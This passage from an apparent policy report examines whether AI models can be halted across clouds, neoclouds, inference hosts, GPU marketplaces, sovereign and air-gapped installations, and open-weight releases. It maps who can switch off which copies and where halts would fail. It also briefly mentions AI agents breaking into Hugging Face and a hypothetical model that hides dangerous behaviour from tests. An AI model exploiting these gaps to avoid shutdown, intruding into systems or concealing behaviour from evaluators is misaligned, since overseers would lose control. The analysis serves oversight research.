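Distance matters less. Google recommends regional endpoints to customers who need quick responses, but the few milliseconds saved are small compared with the time a large model takes to generate a long answer.

Laws and company policies on data residency, which limit where an organisation's data may go, create stronger demand for particular locations. Anthropic's guides list a 10% surcharge for regional or multi-region endpoints on Bedrock and Google Cloud, and for keeping requests in the United States on Claude Platform on AWS. Some customers would rather go without a model than send data to the wrong place. Microsoft's documentation confirms that Foundry had no European data zone for Claude in July 2026. InfoQ (2026) quoted an anonymous Reddit user who claimed that a client, a large Dutch bank,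 barred Anthropic's models on Foundry for this reason, though the comment is weak evidence.

Buying Claude through a cloud provider can also simplify procurement. Large companies often commit to spending a certain amount with a provider, and Claude usage in Foundry can count towards that commitment, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. The customer also keeps its existing sign-in system, network rules and invoice. Microsoft argues that most corporate AI projects stall over procurement, governance, networking and data rather than model quality. Microsoft profits if customers believe this, but Anthropic's effort to build four or more separate sales routes suggests that Anthropic believes it too.

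Commercial deals between developers and clouds decide which of these routes exist, and the deals have become less exclusive. In November 2025, Microsoft could advertise Azure as the only cloud with both Claude and GPT frontier models, but AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock* now advertises the latest GPT models alongside Claude. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets separate data rules for OpenAI's closed and open-weight models, so the GPT models on Bedrock include both kinds.

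When OpenAI gained access to AWS's customers, it also added another company that would have to act to halt its newest models. Halting Google's Gemini involves fewer companies. Copilot gets Gemini from Google Cloud, where Google is both the developer and the cloud provider and can stop the model with one internal decision.

### Many sellers, one instruction

Counting regions or sellers overstates the difficulty of a halt if they all depend on the same few operators. Claude Fable 5 is available in dozens of regions and through several layers of sellers, but Anthropic, AWS and Google could together stop it on every route in the table. Anthropic can refuse requests without anyone's permission wherever it runs the model itself, which includes its own API, Claude Platform on AWS, both versions in Foundry and one of the two versions at Google Cloud. It needs AWS to act on Bedrock and Google to act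 on Google's own version. Copilot and the resellers have no Claude weights of their own, so they lose access when the companies that host the model for them stop serving it.

Within AWS or Google, the number of regions is mainly a technical problem because one company owns the account check in all of them. A change to that check should spread through the systems the company uses for every other update. The operators may still finish at different times, as they did with Anthropic's routing repair in 2025, but they would not have to negotiate with each region.

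It is less clear how firmly AWS and Google are bound to follow Anthropic's instruction. Their documentation on Claude mentions no duty to withdraw a model at the developer's request and no deadline for doing so, though their contracts with Anthropic may include such terms. Developers do seem to keep some control over models on other companies' platforms. In May 2026, for example, Microsoft told Foundry customers that access to Claude Mythos Preview was "solely at Anthropic's discretion". Bedrock customers can raise their limit to 5 million input tokens a minute "without additional Anthropic approval", which implies that higher limits need its approval.

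Both clouds also have strong commercial reasons to cooperate, since a developer would be unlikely to give its next model to a provider that kept serving the last one against its wishes. That incentive is weaker if the developer goes bankrupt or a government orders the provider to keep the model running. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best test of what the two clouds do in practice.

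The cloud companies can also act alone. AWS may suspend a customer's access to any model if the customer breaks AWS's terms or ignores its questions, and nothing in Bedrock's design would stop AWS from blocking everyone's access to Fable 5 through the service.

Someone has to notice a problem before anyone can order a halt, and offering the model through several platforms makes problems harder to notice. AWS keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic on Bedrock for up to 30 days, except that of some large customers. Automated systems search it for abuse, and AWS staff may review what they flag. AWS does not share the stored prompts and answers with Anthropic. On Foundry, Anthropic's safety systems flag suspicious content for Anthropic to review. If a group of attackers used Fable 5 through both platforms, each company would see only part of the pattern, and Anthropic would depend on AWS to tell it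 about the activity on Bedrock.

Copilot also offers Kimi K2.7 Code, whose developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has no such control. Moonshot published the model's weights, and GitHub and Microsoft run their own copies on Azure machines in the United States. Moonshot never receives customers' prompts and could not switch those copies off.

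## What do neoclouds, inference hosts and GPU marketplaces add?

Many companies besides the big clouds own or rent machines that run AI models. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack, mainly rent out large clusters of AI chips, often to frontier developers. Inference hosts, such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten, run models, mostly open-weight ones, and sell access to them. GPU marketplaces, such as Vast.ai and RunPod, match people who need chips with those who have them, including small operators.

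These businesses affect a halt differently. When Anthropic rents machines from a neocloud, it still decides which models run on them, so the neocloud adds a supplier but not another weight holder. An inference host with its own copy of an open-weight model is a weight holder, and so is anyone who downloads that model onto a machine rented through a marketplace. Some companies fit more than one description. Fluidstack began as a marketplace, and the market research firm Synergy Research Group counts Together AI as a neocloud.

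### Renting to the frontier developers

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. During 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing to serve customers and the rest for research and training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's.

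CoreWeave (2026) reported in November that it had more than 1.7 GW of active power, twice as much as in January, and contracts for more than 4.6 GW. It listed OpenAI among the customers that had expanded their business with it but didn't give OpenAI's share. A year earlier, Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue* (2025) had reported a new contract with OpenAI worth $6.5 billion. But all of CoreWeave's active capacity in January was less than half of what OpenAI was using, so OpenAI must have relied mostly on others.

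Oracle is a larger supplier, and some analysts count it as a hyperscaler. It provides the computing at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, which has a capacity of 824 MW, about half of CoreWeave's worldwide total. But Oracle also often leases data center space from other companies. Fortune (2025) cited a report by the investment bank TD Cowen that the leading cloud companies had leased more than 7.4 GW of US data center capacity in one quarter. Oracle leased the most, much of it for OpenAI.

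Anthropic's biggest neocloud partner is Fluidstack. The two companies announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, and Fluidstack (2025) said it would custom-build the sites in New York and Texas. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone agreed to finance another gigawatt of chips for Anthropic, and Reuters reported that the chips would go into Fluidstack-operated sites from the middle of the year. Fluidstack has also leased a 245 MW site in Louisiana for Anthropic from Hut 8, a data center developer. ICT Business' *Anthropic Signs New US Data Center Power Deal* puts the potential size of that partnership at 2,295 MW.

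Most of this capacity is still planned. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's chips at Lake Mariner, a Fluidstack site in New York State, had only 42 MW of power in August, and projected 378 MW for early 2027. Anthropic also rents about 300 MW at SpaceX's Colossus data centers in Memphis for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Capacity's *Anthropic’s $2tn IPO is really a bet on owning data centres* (2026).

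Anthropic runs its own replicas in all these buildings, so the consent of Fluidstack or SpaceX matters only if Anthropic refuses to stop a model, or has lost control of its own systems and someone has to switch off the machines from outside.

### From the owner of the chips to the app

At Lake Mariner, at least four companies have a role in the same building. Epoch AI lists AI XPV Platform as the owner of the chips, which are Google's TPUs. TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner turned data center developer, has disclosed that it is working on the site with Fluidstack, which leases the buildings. Anthropic is the likely user of the chips, according to Epoch AI.

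AI XPV Platform appears to be the kind of financing company that Epoch AI describes in its account of the Apollo deal. Investors lent $34.5 billion to a separate company that owns the chips, and Anthropic pays to lease them. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has to support the debt only after a default. The ownership is not entirely clear, because a Russian trade report, ServerNews' *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic* (2026), describes Anthropic as buying a million TPUs directly from Broadcom, while Fluidstack sets up and maintains the equipment.

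Suppose a student asks a question in a tutoring app that buys Claude through OpenRouter, and Anthropic's router sends the question to Lake Mariner. Answering it then involves six parties besides the student, from the tutoring app to the owner of the chips. The table shows what each party could probably see and stop, inferred from the work it does. Their contracts may give them more or fewer rights.

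| Party | Example | What it can probably see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | AI XPV Platform | Lease payments | Little at short notice, though it might reclaim the chips after a default |
| Landlord | TeraWulf | Electricity use, cooling and visitors | Power to a hall or the whole building |
| Neocloud | Fluidstack | Faulty machines and the volume of network traffic | Individual servers or their network connection |
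| Operator of the model | Anthropic | The model, the account and the prompts | Accounts, replicas and its own copies of the weights |
| Reseller | OpenRouter | Prompts and answers passing through | Its own customers' access |
| Application | The tutoring app | Its students' questions and the answers | Its own use of the model |

For an open-weight model, an inference host would take Anthropic's place in the table. The host would have the same powers, but only over its own replicas.

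The companies at the top of the table could stop the most machines, but they know the least about what is running on them. If a government asked TeraWulf to stop Claude Fable 5, TeraWulf could cut the power to a building, which would also stop every other model inside. But it could not easily find out whether Fable 5 was running there. Anthropic could tell it in moments, but if Anthropic were cooperating, nobody would need TeraWulf to cut the power.

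Some neoclouds see more of what their customers run. CoreWeave recently launched Forge, a set of tools for training, testing and running models on its machines. A customer that uses such tools probably reveals the names of its jobs and perhaps of its models, which is much more than it would reveal by renting bare servers and installing everything itself.

There can also be fewer or more links than at Lake Mariner. In July 2026, Anthropic signed a 20-year lease directly with TeraWulf for a site in Hawesville, Kentucky. According to CNA's *TeraWulf gets credit backstop from Google for Anthropic data-center project*, the site will have about 401 MW for computing and should begin opening in the second half of 2027. Microsoft, by contrast, rents some of its capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, as Epoch AI notes. A company that thinks it is using a Microsoft data center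 may therefore be using another company's.

Outsiders struggle to keep track of these arrangements. In July, Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026) listed Fluidstack as the owner and two users, Anthropic and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. The August entry lists a different owner and only Anthropic as a user. Epoch may have split the site into two entries, since the July entry also included NVIDIA chips and had more than twice the power. Lockwood, a researcher who keeps a public list of Fluidstack's sites, marks some of the links to Anthropic as confirmed and others as speculation. A regulator with legal powers could ask the companies, but it would first have to know which ones to ask.

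### How an inference host moves its load

If a model's licence allows it, an inference host can download the published weights, optionally compress them, and sell access to the model. It often runs the model on other companies' machines. Baseten sorts its potential suppliers into hyperscalers, neoclouds and resellers such as SF Compute Company, a secondary market for GPU time.

Hosts rent GPUs in three ways. They reserve large blocks for months or years at a discount, pay more for individual servers on demand, and fill gaps with "spot" machines, which are cheaper because the supplier can take them back at short notice, often minutes. Spot rental matters for halts because it means suppliers already have routine, automatic ways to remove a customer from a machine quickly, though they don't normally know which machines are running a particular model.

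The host's control plane treats all these machines as a single pool. Suppose the host wants 100 replicas of Mistral Large 4, each on its own eight-GPU server. The control plane searches the free servers at every supplier, rules out those with too little memory or in a country where the customers' data may not go, and loads the weights onto 100 of the rest. Each cluster then reports how busy it is, and the control plane adds or removes replicas as demand changes.

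Now suppose that the replicas are spread evenly over four suppliers and one of them refuses to run the model any longer. The host loses 25 replicas. In what Baseten calls an active-active design, all the clusters were already handling requests, so the other 75 replicas take over immediately:

100 ÷ 75 ≈ 1.33

Each has to handle a third more work, which it can do if it was running at less than three-quarters of its capacity. In an active-passive design, an idle standby cluster takes the traffic instead. Meanwhile, the control plane looks for 25 replacement servers elsewhere. The software doesn't need to distinguish a supplier that has withdrawn over safety from one that has had a power cut, so a system built to survive outages will also survive a refusal.

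This depends on finding spare machines, which is currently difficult. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November 2026 that it could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) also reports that rents for two older generations of NVIDIA chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter. A host that lost a quarter of its servers might have to pay much more to replace them, or run a slower service for weeks. A host with customers in regulated industries has even fewer options, because the new supplier generally has to meet the same security standards as the old one.

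If several large suppliers refused at the same time, the hosts would compete for the same few spare servers, and many replicas would probably have no server to run on. One supplier acting alone is unlikely to cause much more than inconvenience.

It is far easier to go to the host. Its engineers can set the replica count to zero once, and the control plane will remove the replicas from every supplier. The host can then delete the weights from its storage. A model spread over four clouds is therefore almost as easy to stop as a model on one if the host agrees, but much harder to stop if it doesn't.

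The number of sellers listed for a model on comparison sites is a poor measure of how many weight holders somebody would have to contact to halt it. A site may list both a reseller and the host whose endpoint it uses, which counts one set of replicas twice. The sites also leave out some copies, such as those of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code that GitHub and Microsoft run for Copilot users. A bank that runs the same model only for its own staff would also have no reason to advertise it.

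The listed countries and prices need similar care. A seller's address may be where the company is registered rather than where its servers are. A low price may mean that the host is more efficient, that it is losing money to attract customers, or that it has compressed the model more heavily. You can't infer from the price how many copies the host runs. Anyone planning a halt would need to know who holds the weights and everywhere they store them. Nobody has such a list for a popular open-weight model, because people can download the weights and run them without telling the developer.

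### Renting a few chips at a time

A GPU marketplace rents customers machines with no model installed. The customer chooses a machine by price, memory and location, installs serving software and downloads model weights, in effect becoming the model's operator. The marketplace knows which account is paying and which machines that account uses. Either the marketplace or the machine's owner can end the rental, but neither has much reason to look at what is running.

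Marketplace deals are usually small. Sacra's *Fluidstack Anchors Anthropic Data Centers* estimates that Fluidstack's average about $340,000, while its contracts for dedicated clusters average more than $100 million. These are an outside firm's estimates, and Fluidstack may not be typical of marketplaces, but the gap is so large that moderate errors in the figures wouldn't change the conclusion.

Still, $340,000 buys a lot of inference. Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour, a round figure for illustration:

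8 GPUs × $3 × 8,760 hours = about $210,000 a year

The average deal would then pay for one eight-GPU server for about 19 months. If each chip has enough memory, that server could hold a complete copy of a very large model and answer requests around the clock.

Many marketplace machines couldn't run a frontier-sized model, however. A high-end gaming card has perhaps 32 GB of memory. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, even compressed to 352.3 GB, would need at least twelve such cards for its weights alone, and ordinary connections between the cards would make it slow. Small operators with gaming hardware are more likely to run smaller models, so the marketplace machines that matter most for frontier-sized models are those with data center chips.

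Ending a marketplace rental stops that replica quickly, but the customer can rent another machine and start again. Downloading Mistral Large 4's weights takes about 18 minutes at 1 GB per second. A marketplace can ban the account, and identity checks would make it harder to come back under another name, but the customer could still go to a competitor. Marketplaces would therefore have to act together to do much more than interrupt a determined user.

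### The size of the sector

Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% includes Chinese companies and developers with their own chips, so the neoclouds' share must be smaller.

Revenue is distributed similarly. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had 26% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% and CoreWeave 2%, according to Synergy figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). All the neoclouds together had 5% in the first quarter, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Annual Revenue Run Rate Topped Half a Trillion Dollars* (2026).

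Those percentages understate the neoclouds' role in AI, because the market also includes websites, databases and everything else companies put in the cloud. According to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), AI services account for about a third of the $167.7 billion spent in the third quarter. That is roughly $56 billion. CoreWeave's revenue that quarter was $3.66 billion, so if all of it counts as AI services, CoreWeave had between 6% and 7% of the AI services market.

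Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts neocloud revenue at more than $25 billion in 2025, with the last quarter up 223% on the year before. It is unclear how much of this comes from renting out chips, because a few months earlier Synergy's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* listed OpenAI as the largest neocloud, and OpenAI mostly rents chips from others. Synergy's forecast for 2031 should carry little weight for the same reason, and because its chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

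Where people run a particular model matters most here, and neither capacity nor revenue measures that. Hyperscalers use many of their chips for advertising and recommendations, and Microsoft's sales include some capacity that a neocloud owns. The figures do show that a few companies dominate the supply of machines, but small hosts could account for much more of an open-weight model's use than their market share suggests.

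### Many companies, or a few that matter?

This sector arguably makes halts much harder. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* counted nine neoclouds among the 40 largest cloud providers by mid-2026, and there are many smaller hosts and marketplaces. Each has its own managers, lawyers and contracts. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that highly capable open-weight models make controlling AI through computing power partly obsolete, because their use does not depend on a small number of clouds.

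Inference also suits small data centres. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* reports that both developers have been looking for existing sites of 20 to 30 MW, since they can split inference between several while they wait for larger ones. Anthropic has reportedly explored deals in the UK and the Nordic countries. But these sites would mostly add buildings and suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic would still control the models in them, so about the same number of organisations would have to agree to a halt.

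The opposite case rests on the concentration of AI chips in a few companies. Ansari also cites Heim and colleagues, who argue that cloud companies could help governments by keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. If the five largest owners of AI chips and a handful of neoclouds all refused to run a model, its remaining users would share a fraction of the world's capacity. Hosts that rent from those companies would also lose their machines, even if they disagreed with the decision. Such a refusal would involve perhaps a dozen companies rather than thousands, but it would still be difficult to organise and would require some way of detecting the model on rented servers.

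The concentration argument is strong if the aim is to stop a model's use by millions of people, or by very large numbers of agents. It is much weaker if a few surviving copies would be dangerous. Take a single 25 MW building and assume, as before, two kilowatts for each GPU:

25 MW ÷ 2 kilowatts = 12,500 GPUs

12,500 GPUs ÷ 8 per replica ≈ 1,560 replicas

One modest data center whose owner refused to cooperate could therefore run more than 1,500 copies of a model the size of Mistral Large 4, each serving many users at once.

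## What changes when a model runs in a sovereign or disconnected installation?

Some customers choose an AI service partly because a foreign company or government would find it hard to switch off. Sellers often call such services sovereign, meaning that a particular state, or an operator it trusts, has legal or physical control. In practice, they use the word for anything from a promise about where data goes to a server room with no outside connection. How easily the developer could stop the model varies greatly across these arrangements.

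### Data that stays in one area

A data-residency promise gives the customer the least protection against a shutdown, because the cloud company still runs the service. On Bedrock, a customer in Frankfurt can keep requests to Claude Opus 5.5 inside the European Union, and one in London can keep them in London, according to AWS's *Regional availability by models*. Customers in Mumbai and Seoul can use Opus 5.5 only through the global profile, so they have no such option. AWS also offers Fable 5 in its ordinary European regions only through the global profile.

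AWS can still refuse requests in all these regions, so a bank that pays for data residency has some assurance about where its customers' data goes but no assurance that Claude will stay available.

### A separate cloud in Germany

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026 with a first region in Brandenburg, goes further. AWS plans to invest €7.8 billion in it by 2040. Fröhlich and Söldner's *AWS Sovereign Cloud* describes it as a business with its own corporate structure under German law, operated only by staff based in the EU. AWS claims the cloud can keep running even if it loses contact with infrastructure outside the EU, according to Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU*.

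Suppose managers at Amazon's headquarters in Seattle decide that a model in Brandenburg has to stop. Staff at the German Amazon subsidiary that runs the service could stop it, but it is unclear whether engineers in Seattle could. AWS's guide to Bedrock in this cloud doesn't cover remote disablement, who approves software updates from the parent company, or whether a model's license needs renewal. The cloud can run without a connection to America, but we can't infer from this how the German managers would respond to an instruction from their American owner.

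The separation is useful only for models that AWS runs there. In early November 2026, AWS's availability table listed Amazon's Nova Pro and Nova Lite in Brandenburg, but not the 5.5 versions of Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. AWS had announced in May that the newer Nova 2 Lite would follow within months, along with open-weight models from Mistral AI and OpenAI, but the table still had no Brandenburg entry for Nova 2 Lite.

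AWS's documentation does not list Claude Fable 5 as available in Brandenburg, the sovereign cloud's region. The sovereign cloud's documentation site has a page about the model, but that page lists only ordinary commercial regions. AWS seems to publish much the same manual on its sovereign and commercial sites. A European customer that moved to the sovereign cloud for protection against a shutdown would therefore have had to give up the newest Claude models.

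### American government networks

The United States government also buys separate clouds for itself. AWS GovCloud, which serves agencies and their contractors, offers the 5.5 versions of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. In April 2026 it added open-weight models from OpenAI and NVIDIA (AWS, *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). GovCloud is still tied to the commercial service, because a customer must accept a model's license through a linked account in an ordinary AWS region before enabling the model. AWS doesn't explain in its instructions whether cancelling that license would cut off an agency already using the model.

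Classified networks are more isolated. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) announced Bedrock in the Secret-East region with Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, Nova Lite and a model that converts text into numbers for searching. The notice does not cover updates, license expiry or disablement, and it refers customers to AWS for more information.

Claude first reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with AWS and the software company Palantir, which ran the platforms that hosted it, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic would probably need help from the two companies, or from the Pentagon, to stop Claude there. Outsiders would have great difficulty checking whether the model had stopped, because the networks are secret.

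In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that the agreements cover two levels of network, the lower of which holds information classified up to secret. The agreements are evidence that the companies intend to supply AI, but they don't show which models are now running. The Pentagon left Anthropic out because of a dispute over the company's restrictions on military use, according to Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026). With eight suppliers, the Pentagon could lose one model and still have others, so any one developer's refusal is less effective.

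### A connected server in the customer's building

Google sells a version of Gemini as part of Google Distributed Cloud (GDC), its range of systems that run in customers' own buildings. The customer buys a particular Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, and a Google technician comes to install the software. Google manages the software and the customer maintains the hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The product entered public preview in September 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025), and its guide lists a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

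Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines, which are isolated parts of the server designed to keep even the server's owner from reading their contents. The customer has a complete model in its building but, if the protection works, no usable copy of the weights. Google checks over the internet that the virtual machines and the software around them are genuine, a process called remote attestation. These checks create a regular signal, or heartbeat, between the server and Google. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down and stay off until it returns, according to Google Cloud's technical guide.

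This works much like the handle a train driver must keep holding to stop the brakes coming on. Google presents the heartbeat as a security measure, and its guide doesn't mention using it to withdraw a model. Still, if Google stopped responding to a customer's server, Gemini should shut down there about half an hour later, and the customer could not simply turn it back on. Of the on-premises arrangements described here, only this one has a documented mechanism that would let the developer halt a model remotely.

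A damaged internet cable would have the same effect. Google's other on-premises software can run for longer offline. Ordinary programs on a connected cluster can keep running for up to seven days without contact, according to Google Cloud's *Survivability mode*, but they get no updates, and a machine that restarts usually can't rejoin the cluster until the connection returns. A hospital that uses Google's on-premises software for both its patient database and Gemini could still be using the database after an hour offline, but not Gemini.

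### No connection at all

An air-gapped system has no link to the internet or any other outside network, so it cannot send a heartbeat to the vendor. Google's version is "built to operate in a persistent disconnected mode", according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how someone downloads the software elsewhere, carries it in on a portable drive, and checks that the files have not changed on the way.

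It is hard to establish which models run on Google Distributed Cloud. In April 2025 Google Cloud announced that Gemini was available on the product and that the US government had authorized the product for Secret and Top Secret work. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Gemini became generally available in air-gapped form that August. But in June 2026, Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models* listed only two models for air-gapped systems, and both turn text into numbers for tasks such as search rather than write answers. The list may be out of date or cover only part of the product, but it doesn't show which version of Gemini an air-gapped customer gets.

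Google controls these installations mainly through a contract. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, the right to use its software ends with the subscription, and the customer must then stop using Google's models and delete them. Google may suspend the use of its models immediately if the customer breaks the security rules. The terms don't describe a timer that disables the software when a subscription ends, or any way to switch a model off remotely.

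The terms do give Google another way to stop a model. Customers may use the foundation models on its main AI platform, which presumably include Gemini, only in installations that Google operates. They get no license to the models themselves and may not download them. So even when an air gap cuts an installation off from Google's headquarters, Google's operators may still be able to stop the model from inside. But the customer has to let them in, and a defence ministry that wanted to keep the model running could lock them out. Google would then be left with a claim for breach of contract.

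Customers who operate the system themselves have to install each new software release within 30 days of Google's notice. If Google tried to withdraw a feature through an update, a customer could take 30 days to install it without breaching the contract.

| Arrangement | Models on the public list | Who applies updates | Does the right to use it expire? | Can the vendor stop it remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
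| Data residency on Bedrock in the EU | Claude Opus 5.5, but not Fable 5 | AWS | No separate expiry for EU residency | Yes |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Nova Pro and Nova Lite | Probably AWS's EU staff | No public information | The German operator can; unclear for its parent |
| AWS Secret-East | Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 and Nova Lite in November 2025 | No public information | No public information | No public information |
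| Gemini on a connected server | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | No public information | Probably, by ending the heartbeat |
| Google's air-gapped system | Two text-embedding models; Gemini only in announcements | Google's operators, or the customer within 30 days | Yes, with the subscription | No method described |

### Europe's reaction to the June shutdown

These arrangements drew much more political attention after 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The next day, Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) collected responses from politicians across Europe. France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, argued that Europe could not remain an open market for technologies that others design, finance and control. Al Carns, a British MP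 and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals and companies had been testing the model and had lost access to it.

Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, responded that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the shutdown showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes researchers who disagreed about how to get it. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centers and backed by credible trade threats. The threats matter because a contract with Anthropic would not bind the American government.

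Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign a declaration on AI supply chains, which the EU joined in late June. His first request was for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he did not get it, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the US State Department, later dismissed Europe's plans for technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive. By October the EU and Canada were considering a partnership to strengthen their bargaining position and explore alternatives to American AI.

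Businesses seemed less worried than politicians. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Francesca Musiani of the CNRS, France's national research centre, says most European firms still put productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty. The article also cites Google Cloud's agreements with the French defence company Thales for a "sovereign cloud in Germany" and with Telefónica for a similar one in Spain. Both agreements date from May, before the shutdown, so they don't show whether it changed firms' minds.

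### Whose hand is on the switch?

The argument for sovereign control is that if Washington can stop a model in a Munich hospital because the model is dangerous, it can also stop it by mistake or to win a trade dispute, and the hospital has no vote in American elections. Reiners thinks Europeans exaggerate this risk. In his view, the June order was a hasty reaction to an alleged jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards), and a government that wanted to coerce its allies would choose a method less harmful to its own most profitable companies. He may be right about the motive, but losing the model would harm the hospital just as much if the order was merely hasty.

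Reiners recommends that Washington guarantee Europe's access. Without an exception for emergencies, the guarantee would commit the United States to leaving a model running abroad even after finding that it was dangerous. But an exception would leave European buyers with little more protection than before, because Washington cited national security in June.

Under sovereign control, the German operator can still stop a model in Brandenburg and a customer can unplug its own server, but the developer can't stop the model if they disagree or don't know that anything is wrong. Suppose a developer discovers six months after release that its model can hide dangerous behaviour from tests. It could halt the copies it controls at once, but would then have to convince each independent operator to halt the rest, and some operators might not be able to share their own evidence. The June shutdown probably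 made that harder, because a European ministry that remembers it may reasonably wonder whether the next American safety warning is a pretext.

Disconnection has some safety benefits. An agent on an air-gapped network could not have broken into Hugging Face, as OpenAI's agents did in July, unless someone gave it a way out. Such an agent could still damage systems on its own network, and the developer would receive no logs that might reveal the problem. Fixes would also arrive late because someone would have to bring them in on a portable drive.

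For now, the closed models that AWS and Google list for their sovereign and on-premises systems are mostly not their most capable ones, so losing the ability to halt them quickly matters less than it would for Fable 5. American classified networks may be the main exception. European buyers who want high capability and independence can use open-weight models. Reiners warns that these buyers may find Chinese models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi irresistible, because they cost much less to run and, in his view, perform about as well as American models.

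## Can a model be withdrawn once its weights are outside the developer's control?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has a complete copy that neither the developer nor the US government can switch off, which no sovereign cloud offers. This includes people the developer would never have accepted as customers. If the developer later finds that the model is dangerous, it can't stop these copies by closing accounts or shutting down servers, and it may not know whom to warn. For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT License, which requires no registration, as SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack* points out.

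### What the developer can still do

The developer can delete the weights from the site where it published them, usually Hugging Face. That stops new downloads from the official page, but copies people have already saved keep working because serving software loads the weights from a local disk and doesn't need the developer's permission.

A developer can also change the license, but only for later versions. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the successor to GLM-5.2 came with terms close to the MIT License, plus a clause with a $10 billion threshold. A company that dislikes the clause can keep using GLM-5.2 under the old terms. Apache 2.0, another common license, expressly makes its copyright permission irrevocable for anyone who follows its conditions.

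The developer's other option is to ask inference hosts and download sites to drop the model. They may agree to protect their reputations, but a permissive license doesn't oblige them to. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed a modified GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. However, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found similar models still on the site in November.

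A developer has far more control over a model before it publishes the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If the partners had found something alarming, Z.ai could have decided not to release the weights.

Some users value open weights because nobody can recall them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading American models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, so its staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. A recall mechanism that worked on every copy would also have worked on Hugging Face's, perhaps during its investigation. Also in July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need models as capable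 as the attackers'. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic did not sign.

### Two attempts by Microsoft

On 15 April 2024, a Microsoft research team announced WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and published two of them under the Apache 2.0 licence. Microsoft deleted the files a few hours later, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Posting as WizardLM on Hugging Face, the team apologised for skipping a required test for toxic output and promised to release the models again soon. In a later post on its page, the team announced a new paper but no re-release.

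Several people copied the files within a few hours. On 16 April, alpindale uploaded a copy of the larger published model to Hugging Face as *WizardLM-2-8x22B*. It was still there in July 2026, when its page showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Some of those were probably automated, so the number of users may be much smaller.

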